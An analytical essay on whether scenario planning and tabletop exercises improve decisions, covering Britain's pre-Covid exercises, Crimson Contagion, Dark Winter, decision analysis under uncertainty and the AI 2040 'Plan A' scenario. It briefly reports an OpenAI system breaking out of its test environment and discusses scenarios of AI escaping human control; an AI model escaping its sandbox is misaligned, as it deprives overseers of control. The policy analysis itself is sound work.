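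Phadnis and colleagues then tested practitioners in day-long workshops at American transport agencies, where executives and government planners judged investments such as highways, rail lines and ports over a 30-year horizon. The experts gave their advice before they saw any scenario, after working in one, and again after hearing how the investments fared in the others.

At a state transport department, the researchers compared 343 judgements from before and after the workshop. In 55% of them, the expert had changed the advice, their confidence in it, or both. The share of votes in favour of investing fell from 80% to 73%. At an ocean port, 69% of 285 judgements changed, but average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%.

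The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted to use everybody's advice. Some experts might have changed their answers after any day of discussion with colleagues. But the researchers did assign experts to scenarios at random within each type of organisation. After working in a single scenario, experts became keener on investments that were useful in it and less keen on those that weren't. This is a little worrying, because their advice was for the real next 30 years, and a randomly assigned scenario is no evidence about those years.

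After seeing several scenarios, experts preferred more flexible ways of investing. For instance, an agency might buy land for a railway now and decide later whether to build it. Scenario planners hope for this effect, but flexibility usually costs money, so it isn't always the better choice. According to *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, a summary for managers, the studies also covered only a single use of scenarios, so they can't show the effects of years of practice.

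Another experiment, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, had a clearer standard of success. Participants played a business simulation in which they had to change their strategy to do well. Imagining several futures helped them switch by making them believe in a new strategy, although the effect depended on how well they had been doing before. But the same readiness to switch would hurt them in a game where the old strategy was still the best, and the experiment doesn't show whether scenarios help people tell the two situations apart.

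Not every study has found a benefit. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility*, a comparison without full random assignment, found that scenario planning made no significant difference to participants' views of their organisation's agility.

### Why company comparisons cannot settle cause

Comparing companies seems to measure results instead of opinions. In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found that companies that used scenario planning tended to have faster growth, higher returns on capital and higher profitability. Phadnis and colleagues object that stronger firms may simply be more likely to use it.

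Suppose scenario planning has no effect at all, but 60 out of 100 profitable companies use it because they can spare the staff, compared with 30 out of 100 unprofitable ones. Then 60 of the 90 companies that use scenarios are profitable (67%), against 40 of the 110 that don't (36%). A researcher could mistake this gap for a benefit of scenario planning. The same doubt applies to Shell's success after 1973, and Shell is only one company.

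A conclusive test of whether scenarios improve decisions would have to assign companies at random to use them and follow the companies for years, and few boards would agree to that. Pandemic exercises offer a different kind of evidence, because a real pandemic followed them. These exercises can fail in at least four ways. The organisers may choose the wrong scenario, or the players may learn the right lesson but nobody acts on it. Officials may act on a faulty assumption. People may also become more confident without becoming any better able to respond.

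### Britain's wrong pandemic

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought Britain was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the Covid-19 public inquiry she chairs, concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

British officials grouped each kind of risk around a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", which had to be challenging but plausible. Unlike most scenario planners, they set an explicit minimum probability. In 2014 and 2016 they left out any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years. For infectious diseases they had two scenarios, with these assumed numbers of deaths:

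| Risk assessment | Pandemic influenza | Another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

By June 2023 Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in Britain, by official figures. The influenza scenario was more than severe enough to cover a toll of that size, but the 2019 scenario for other new diseases was too small by a factor of about a thousand. Officials had based it entirely on SARS, a coronavirus with about 8,100 known cases worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Their expert committee had called an outbreak of that kind likely and warned that it couldn't estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it, but officials planned as if nothing beyond it would happen.

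Planners expected the influenza scenario to represent every pandemic, so they put little thought into mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine, which can contain a coronavirus before there is a vaccine. The minimum probability didn't prevent this mistake, because they had no estimate of how large an outbreak of a new disease could become.

Officials focused on influenza because it was the greatest pandemic risk, and Hallett agrees that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency-planning secretariat, also told the inquiry that her staff didn't have the capacity to plan for several pandemics. Hallett recommends planning for a wider range of scenarios anyway, and giving less weight to how likely each one is. The inquiry's second report, excerpted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), also puts planning for multiple scenarios first among its lessons. But more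 scenarios would not have been enough, because Britain had already held an exercise about a coronavirus.

### Exercise Alice and Exercise Cygnus

Davies, then England's chief medical officer, commissioned Exercise Alice after South Korea had an outbreak of MERS, a deadlier relative of SARS (Davies, 2016). *The report on Exercise Alice* (Public Health England, 2016) describes a scenario in which travellers bring MERS back from Saudi Arabia and the outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. Health officials spent a day in February 2016 discussing what to do.

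The players' most contentious question was whether to force people who might be infected into quarantine or ask them to isolate at home. South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people, and the players wanted to know how, and whether it had worked. They couldn't settle the question, so they asked for a briefing paper on South Korea and a plan comparing the options. These were two of the exercise's 12 actions, which also included a way to scale up one kind of laboratory test.

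The list of actions has an empty column for who would carry out each one. Some work did follow. In October 2017, for example, Public Health England (2017) had a response plan for MERS cases ready for approval. But nobody finished the South Korean paper or the quarantine plan before Covid-19 arrived. According to government records, ministers first received the Alice report in December 2020. The association that represents local councils learned of the exercise only in 2022.

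Exercise Alice simulated the right kind of virus but on too small a scale. A health service can trace 650 contacts without a national testing system, so a government that had completed all 12 actions would still have been short of laboratories in March 2020. No British exercise before Covid-19 rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger, with more than 950 people taking part over three days. It was set in the seventh week of an imaginary influenza pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Because it started that late, the players never had to decide whether to try to stop the virus early. They learned that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". One of their 22 detailed lessons concerned how much support the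 health service would need from social care if hospitals moved patients into care homes, as they did in the spring of 2020.

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) suggested that each organisation review the lessons and decide whether to do more. This time, however, ministers set up a board to follow up. The board produced a draft emergency law, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act of 2020, and did some work on managing large numbers of deaths. Its work didn't cover the ministers' own requests to consider different pandemic scenarios and more radical ways of controlling transmission. The board didn't meet for a year from November 2018, as officials turned to preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons had still not been fully implemented.

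Hallett thinks Britain would have been far better prepared if officials had acted on what they learned from exercises. That is very likely true of social care and hospital capacity, which came up repeatedly. It is harder to say how many lives this would have saved. South Korea and Taiwan expanded testing quickly in 2020, but they had learned from real outbreaks of MERS and SARS. Their success is good evidence that laboratories and contact tracers help, but weaker evidence on whether a game can persuade a government to pay for them.

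Planning for a no-deal exit took staff away from pandemic work, but it also left the government with people and supplies that were useful when Covid-19 arrived. The government had recruited about 15,000 people for the planning, whom it could redeploy, and had built up stocks of some critical medicines.

### Confidence without capacity

Of the 32 participants in Exercise Alice, 21 filled in a feedback form, and all 21 agreed that the exercise had achieved its aim. Public Health England also reported that participants thought it gave assurance about how prepared the health services were. But the exercise added no laboratories, beds or protective equipment. The discussion was probably worthwhile, but the forms measured only whether participants thought so.

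The players in Cygnus concluded that the country was not ready. Yet Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that he had found it reassuring to hear about the exercise and the board that was dealing with its results. The board stopped meeting within months.

Organisers could guard against this by measuring practical changes rather than opinions. For testing, they could record laboratories' daily capacity before the exercise and again a year later. Hallett similarly recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, a published report within three months of each emergency exercise, and a published plan within six months that names who will do what. She also wants outside experts to challenge the assumptions.

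### Crimson Contagion

America's exercise resembled the real pandemic much more closely. Between January and August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises in which tourists bring a new influenza virus home from China. Twelve states and many federal agencies took part. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fall ill and 586,000 die.

The players were unsure which federal agency was in charge, and states got conflicting guidance on issues like closing schools. Officials also concluded that the country couldn't make enough masks and other protective equipment. They wrote a draft report in October 2019, which the *New York Times* made public the following March, when hospitals were already running short of that equipment.

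The White House said it had responded to the exercise with an executive order in September 2019 on improving influenza vaccines. Slow vaccine production was a weakness, but the order didn't provide for buying masks or settle who was in charge. In March 2020, in the middle of the crisis, the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to FEMA, the emergency-management agency.

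The main exercise took place in August, and the first Covid-19 cases appeared in December, which left the government about four months to act on the results. That was enough time to decide who was in charge, so the confusion over leadership was avoidable, but it was hardly enough to build a mask industry. However, officials shouldn't have needed an exercise to learn about the mask shortage, because the government had never replaced most of the masks it handed out from the national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

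### Dark Winter and the number ten

An exercise can also be too persuasive. In Dark Winter, a two-day game at Andrews Air Force Base in June 2001, the players, mostly former officials, acted as the National Security Council responding to a fictional terrorist release of smallpox in three American states. Former senator Sam Nunn played the President. The organisers, led by a Johns Hopkins biodefence centre, assumed that the attack infected 3,000 people and that each case infected ten more. The country had about 12 million doses of vaccine, and the players soon ran short. In the organisers' worst case, with no effective control measures, the fourth generation of infections would bring 3 million cases and 1 million deaths.

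That projection depends heavily on the assumption that each case infects ten people. Three rounds of transmission then turn 3,000 cases into 3,000 × 10³, or 3 million. If each case infects three people, the same calculation gives 3,000 × 3³, or 81,000, about 37 times fewer.

The designers had based their figure of ten on outbreaks that travellers started in Europe in the twentieth century. Critics replied that smallpox had usually spread more slowly. Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used three as the main assumption in a model they published later in 2001. That December, in *Nature*, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach put the figure at between 3.5 and 6, and noted that other recent estimates ranged from 1.5 to more than 20. Ten was therefore defensible for the first days of an attack, before doctors had identified the disease, but much less so for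 several generations of infection in a row, once people had begun to isolate patients and avoid crowds.

Nunn told Congress about the game that July, and Vice-President Dick Cheney reportedly watched a video of it within days of the 11 September attacks. In November the government ordered enough vaccine to give the country a dose for nearly every American. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that about half a million troops would have to be vaccinated, and offered the vaccine to a similar number of health workers, with millions of emergency workers to follow.

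Nobody can say how much of this was due to Dark Winter. The government might well have done the same without the exercise, given the September 11 attacks, the anthrax letters that followed, and fears that Iraq had smallpox.

The disputed number also mattered more for deciding whether to vaccinate people in advance than for deciding whether to buy vaccine. Buying vaccine made sense whether each case infected three people or ten, and stored doses harm nobody. Vaccinating people in advance was riskier, because the vaccine kills one or two of every million first-time recipients. Whether to take that risk depends on how fast the disease would spread and how likely an attack is, and the game couldn't establish either. Most health workers declined the vaccine. About 39,000 civilians had received it by the end of 2003, and some of them developed inflammation of the heart.

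The organisers could have reduced the danger by running the game once with ten and once with three, then comparing what the players recommended. Games about AI include similar assumptions, such as the speed of AI progress, which the organisers of the game Adler describes took from *AI 2027*. A president who has three months to respond will probably want different laws from one who has five years, so a recommendation that players make in both cases deserves more trust.

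### What AI exercises have changed

The best-documented result of an AI exercise is a modest one, a voluntary guide on how companies and governments should share information about attacks involving AI systems. The American cybersecurity agency CISA published it in January 2025, drawing on two tabletop exercises it held in 2024 with about 150 specialists from government and industry. The guide may well be useful, but Britain also wrote many guides before Covid-19 and was still poorly prepared.

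Written scenarios have also had some documented use. Britain's health department adapted the government's AI scenarios for its own planning, but it has not shown that they changed any particular decision. Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, which is evidence that the story reached the White House, but not that it influenced decisions there.

Evidence that the larger AI games lead to better decisions is missing. RAND has published its players' recommendations, and the facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* have published the patterns they noticed, but neither has linked a game to a law, a budget or a company's decision to delay a release. OpenAI confirms that it holds exercises but doesn't publish the results. Some games may have changed decisions in private. Officials don't usually announce that a game changed their minds, and many games are too recent for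 a budget or law to have followed. But the organisers can't expect outsiders to assume an effect, especially when the main evidence for it is the players' enthusiasm, which Alice's players also showed.

Hallett's deadlines would help here. RAND published its report on *Robot Insurgency* within months of the sessions, but it can't publish an action plan for the American government because its players attend as individuals and don't commit their departments to anything. A department that sends people to a game could publish its own list of actions, with a name and a date beside each.

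RAND says it has held hundreds of simulations, so it is also in a good position to run the missing experiment. It could recruit officials who want to play, choose half at random to go first, and ask the rest to wait six months. Before the second half play, researchers could give both groups the same unfamiliar AI crisis to handle on paper and have experts grade the answers without knowing who had played. They could also count how many people in each group had since written a contingency plan, tested an emergency contact list or asked for money to fix a weakness.

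## When a decision needs probabilities and when scenarios are enough

After an exercise produces a list of proposals, a department still has to decide which ones to fund. Forecasters think it needs probabilities to do this, while planners in the Shell tradition think it doesn't. Which side is right depends on the proposal, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a government considers two futures. In the fast one, AI takes over AI research within two years and causes a national emergency. In the slow one, neither happens. The government can spend £10 billion on emergency capacity, such as backup communications and teams that take infected systems offline. This would prevent a £100 billion loss in the fast future and achieve nothing in the slow one.

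If *p* is the probability of the fast future, the expected saving is 100*p* and the cost is 10 either way. The capacity is worth buying if 100*p* is more than 10, so the break-even probability is 10%.

The government doesn't need to know *p* exactly. Two advisers who estimate it at 20% and 70% disagree a great deal about AI but should agree about the capacity, because both estimates are above the break-even point. If their estimates are 4% and 20%, which are on opposite sides of that point, they have to settle the argument. Probabilities of AI risk may be unreliable, but a rough one is good enough when it is far from the break-even point.

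The break-even point is itself a guess, because it depends on how well the capacity would work. If the capacity prevented only half the loss, *p* would have to exceed 20%. A cautious government might also buy it at a lower probability than the formula suggests, since losing £100 billion at once could do more than ten times the damage of losing £10 billion.

### Options that always pay and options that can do harm

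Suppose the government could instead hire technical experts, for a net benefit of 10 in the fast future and 3 in the slow one. Hiring them is better than doing nothing in either future, so that choice doesn't require a probability. RAND's players wanted robust options of this kind when they looked for responses that would be worthwhile whoever was to blame. The Government Office for Science published its AI scenarios partly to help departments find policies "resilient to different AI futures".

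Whether to pass a strict law on training AI, by contrast, depends on *p*, the probability of the fast future. Suppose the law would prevent the emergency altogether, for a net benefit of 120 in the fast future, but cost 60 in lost growth in the slow one. It beats doing nothing only if 120*p* is more than 60(1 − *p*), which means *p* has to be above one third. Anyone who supports or opposes such a law is therefore taking a position on *p*, even if they don't state it.

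If the government can choose only one option, it can compare the options by regret, which is how much worse an option turns out in a given future than the best choice for that future.

| Option | Benefit if fast | Benefit if slow | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 120 | 3 | 120 |
| Hire experts | 10 | 3 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Emergency capacity | 90 | −10 | 30 | 13 | 30 |
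| Strict law | 120 | −60 | 0 | 63 | 63 |

A government that can't agree on *p* might pick the emergency capacity, the option with the smallest maximum regret. Hiring experts does badly by this measure, even though it is the only option that helps in both futures. If the government can agree on *p*, hiring experts is the best single choice below about 14%, the capacity is best from there to 62.5%, and the law is best above that. More generally, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) write in *Future Indices*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that robustness "comes at a cost" and that policy should target a scenario more closely as it becomes more probable.

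If the government can afford both the experts and the capacity, it should hire the experts whatever the value of *p* and use *p* only to decide whether to pay for the capacity. Probabilities matter most when options compete for the same money or rule each other out.

### How the choice of scenarios changes the answer

The result of comparing regrets depends on which futures are in the table, even though the method seems to avoid probabilities. Suppose a planner adds a third future, in which AI is fast and hackers disable half of the emergency capacity. The capacity then averts a loss of only 50, for a net benefit of 40, while the law's net benefit is still 120. The capacity's largest regret rises from 30 to 80 and the law's stays at 63, so a planner using this method would now choose the law.

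This happens even if everyone thinks the third future has a one-in-a-thousand chance. For a government using probabilities, such a future would lower the capacity's expected benefit by about 0.05, which wouldn't change the decision. So whoever decides which futures are plausible enough to include in the table is judging how likely they are, and that judgement can determine the policy.

A robust option has a similar weakness, since it is robust only across the scenarios somebody wrote. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* quotes an official who hopes all departments will use the British set as "a shared baseline". This would make their plans more consistent, but departments would also overlook the same possibilities.

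The Centre for Future Generations did not assign likelihoods to its own AI scenarios, but in *The closing window for AI governance* it advises governments to pair scenario exercises with "specific, quantified projections".

### Turning a scenario into questions

Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a way to combine the two methods in 2020. They argued that scenarios often give "too panoramic a view of the future to be useful" and that forecasts are too narrow (quoted in Axios, *A new science of prediction*, 2020). Even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away, so Scoblic and Tetlock ask them short-term questions rather than how likely a distant scenario is. They start with contrasting scenarios, look for signposts that people could observe soon, and turn these into a cluster of questions. As the forecasts change, they adjust their view of the scenarios.

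Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will China threaten American interests?" is too vague to pass. To see whether the world was heading for "Triumphant China", a RAND scenario for 2050, they suggested asking whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, which does pass.

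It grew by about 5%, but this revealed very little, because growth above 10% was unlikely in every scenario. A good question has an answer that is much more likely in one scenario than in the others. For "Take-Off", the most extreme of the British government's AI scenarios, a cluster might look like this:

| Question, for the end of 2027 | What "yes" would suggest |
|---|---|
| Will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google announce that an AI trained its successor with no human researchers involved? | Towards "Take-Off" |
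| Will the American or British government report that an AI damaged critical infrastructure without a person instructing it to? | Towards "Take-Off" |
| Will the United States and China sign an agreement that limits the training of advanced AI? | Away from "Take-Off", in which they race |
| Will the longest software task that METR finds AI can complete grow by less than half during 2027? | Towards "Slow Burn" |

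Suppose a sceptical ministry gives "Take-Off" an 8% chance, just too low to justify the emergency capacity. The ministry thinks the announcement in the first question has a 60% chance if "Take-Off" is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. On these estimates, 80 of 1,000 possible futures lead to "Take-Off", and 48 of those 80 include the announcement. Of the other 920, 276 include it. If the announcement comes, the chance of "Take-Off" is 48 out of 324, or about 15%, and the ministry should build the capacity. If it doesn't come, the chance falls to about 5%.

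The ministry may be able to update its estimate before it knows whether the announcement will come. It should start by giving the announcement a 32% probability. If good forecasters raise that to 60%, the chance of "Take-Off" becomes 0.6 × 14.8% + 0.4 × 4.7%, or about 10.8%. Scoblic and Tetlock consider this early warning the main advantage over ordinary signposts, which are useful only once the event has happened.

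The weak point is the step from the questions back to the scenario. Forecasters can later check whether the announcement came, but they cannot score the 60% and 30% that link it to "Take-Off". They can also easily count the same evidence twice. If a second, independent question with the same two-to-one ratio is also answered "yes", the chance of "Take-Off" rises to about 26%. If the second event was only a consequence of the first, such as a jump in the company's share price, the chance should stay at 15%.

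Because the British scenarios overlap, the ministry would do better to ask directly about the emergency it wants to prepare for. The capacity would be just as useful if that emergency happened in a world otherwise unlike "Take-Off".

### What happened when CSET tried it

CSET published a simplified trial in the same month as Scoblic and Tetlock's article, using about 1,000 forecasters, most of them graduate students. Page and colleagues wrote three scenarios for 2025. The AI industry booms in two of them, with tension between the United States and China rising in "Tense Economic-Security Balance" and falling in "Virtually Integrated". In "Domestic & Securitized", the industry declines and tension rises. They left out a scenario in which the industry declines and tension falls because they thought it unlikely.

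They broke each scenario into trends, such as rising tension, and chose measures for each trend. For each measure, they divided the gap between the crowd's forecast and a projection from past data by the width of the projection's 95% range. For example, the crowd expected trade between the two countries to be $505 billion in 2021. That was $142 billion below the projection, whose range was $156 billion wide, so the score was 0.9. Averaging this with the scores for visas, public opinion and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace gave 0.6 for rising tension.

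The preliminary result favoured the two scenarios with rising tension, and tension did rise. The AI industry also boomed, so by 2025 the world most resembled "Tense Economic-Security Balance". But the method deserves little credit for this, because the crowd's trade forecast was far too low and trade turned out to be a poor measure of tension. Trade in 2021 was about $655 billion, close to the projection.

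The largest score was 5.2, for a rise in remote software jobs during the pandemic, and it pointed towards "Virtually Integrated". A plain average of the trends would have put that scenario first, at about 0.9, against 0.3 for "Tense Economic-Security Balance". Page and colleagues chose not to combine the trends into one score because they thought this would magnify any errors in choosing and weighting them. They were probably right, but their decision left readers of the table to make the final judgement about the scenarios.

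*AI Pathways*, a more recent set of AI scenarios, has questions on Metaculus about the main milestones in each scenario. Its $5,000 prize rewarded good comments rather than accurate forecasts. The questions stay open until 2030, so it is too early to know whether they help.

### Testing a policy inside one story

Writing a scenario can also help show whether a policy makes sense, before anyone asks how likely the scenario is. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from October 2025, challenges anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible, detailed scenario in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every government and company has already done what best serves its interests, and has to explain why if one hasn't.

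Some proposals turn out to have no content. Others, such as retraining office workers for new jobs that AI could also do, rest on a bad analogy. "Beat China to AGI" doesn't include a plan for the year after winning. A law making AI companies liable for harm might prevent some risky products, but it wouldn't settle what a company should do if it suspected that its best model was misaligned and a Chinese rival was two months behind.

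The group's best example of finding a problem without probabilities is a mistake in its own work. In an early version of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before AI could outperform the best programmers. The writers then realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the technology for checking didn't exist. Earlier in the story, they added a crash programme to develop that technology, and they moved the programme up their list of real-world policies.

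Scrutiny of this kind can show that a plan is broken but not that it is good. The AI Futures Project compares it to asking a building firm for blueprints, which a client should demand even though they don't guarantee the firm the contract. It also warns that readers can't tell which steps the writers are confident about, and that the writers may come to overestimate the chance of a future they have described in detail. A reader of the proposal added that governments often act on ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may not test the plan against the opponents it would face.

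A writer who invents every actor's response is also likely to make the plan look better than it is. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he hopes the next step will be war games in which someone's job is to break the plan.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the scenario in which it found its mistake, in July 2026. It calls the scenario "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. In 2029 the United States and China agree to slow down and to let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Companies must publish their AI research, which lets firms in other countries catch up. Governments pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts. They spend several years on making more powerful systems safe, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

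Only the adoption of the plan is a recommendation. The authors say that what follows from it is a prediction, so most of the story is a forecast with an "if" in front. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains that America is wise in the story because the writers say so, while other countries have to behave believably. The plan therefore depends on several forecasts:

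- that China would accept the deal
- that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips
- that a secret project using the remaining chips would take more than a decade to become dangerous
- that the agreement would last long enough

Estimates also differ on how much computing power affects the speed of AI progress. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of further research, estimates that a tenth of the computing power would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. A few weeks later, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the effect was about threefold, below Larsen's range.

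The difference between Kokotajlo's and Larsen's figures matters if the deal collapses. Computing power would keep growing during the deal, and Tom Davidson warns in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that this would make a later race much faster. If computing power had grown a hundredfold and the effect worked the same way in both directions, the race would be about nine times faster on Kokotajlo's figure and 36 times faster on Larsen's.

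The proposed safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country could use switches installed in advance to destroy the data centres built under the deal, which would return both to roughly the computing power they started with. But the knowledge gained during the deal would remain. Davidson points out that companies would have published algorithms that the deal had banned them from using, and that a country that broke the deal could start using them almost at once.

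### The dispute over the American-Chinese agreement

*AI 2040* sets out a plan that its authors don't expect governments to follow. Their individual estimates of the chance ranged from 3% to 15%, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Kokotajlo later raised his estimate from 15% to 18%, after an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment. Friedman argues that a stress test can't simply assume the political change the plan depends on.

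This is only partly right. A recommendation to a president can assume that the president follows it, just as advice to stop smoking can be good even if most patients ignore it. But Plan A also needs Congress, the courts and the AI companies to cooperate, and it has to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036. No president can choose those outcomes, so Plan A depends on forecasts of them.

They have forecast some of this, and Friedman reports their estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. This number matters more to the recommendation than the chance of adoption. Suppose that, compared with having no deal, a lasting one brings a gain of *G* and a failed one a loss of *L*. The deal is worth signing if 0.52*G* is more than 0.48*L*, which means *L* must be less than about 1.08 times *G*. The deal easily meets this condition if a failed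 one still provides several useful years, but it might not if failure leads to a race 36 times faster.

The case for the plan also rests on how bad the alternatives are. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan. He still recommends it because he thinks every other course is worse.

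The most detailed objection to the deal concerns what happens when the two governments disagree. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. A critic asks in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* why either country would give the other such power over its economy without any rules for settling these disputes. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include, that he would welcome a better proposal, and that even this arrangement would improve on the present. That may be true, but a government would want to know the rules before deciding whether to sign. Scenario scrutiny, which the authors recommend to others, should have caught this gap because it involves asking what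 happens next.

The same critic doubts that China would think it needed a deal. America's lead in AI is perhaps eight months, and China leads in robots, batteries and electricity. Kokotajlo answers that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But both countries have to want it at the same time. Friedman notes that the terms most attractive to Beijing, such as access to American research and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. The story leaves out that possibility because it assumes America will act wisely.

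Readers also struggled to tell the forecasts from the hopes. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, called this "selective optimism". Larsen pointed him to a supplement that separates the two. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks any story of this kind will have the problem. The main text could still label each major turn as a choice the authors recommend, a consequence they expect or a piece of luck, and give probabilities for the consequences.

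The criticism has had some effect. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret a plot in which almost nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first and would make a deal more likely. Larsen has asked for rival scenarios, including one that starts with domestic regulation and one in which frontier AI development stops.

Some of the plan's forecasts will be testable soon. Friedman notes that Plan A's own assessment lists core parts of the inspection system as not started or behind schedule, although they have to be ready in about three years in the story. Forecasters could now estimate the probability that, before 2029, American and Chinese experts will jointly test a device for monitoring AI training. If a test looks unlikely, a government that likes Plan A should pay for the device before it negotiates the treaty.
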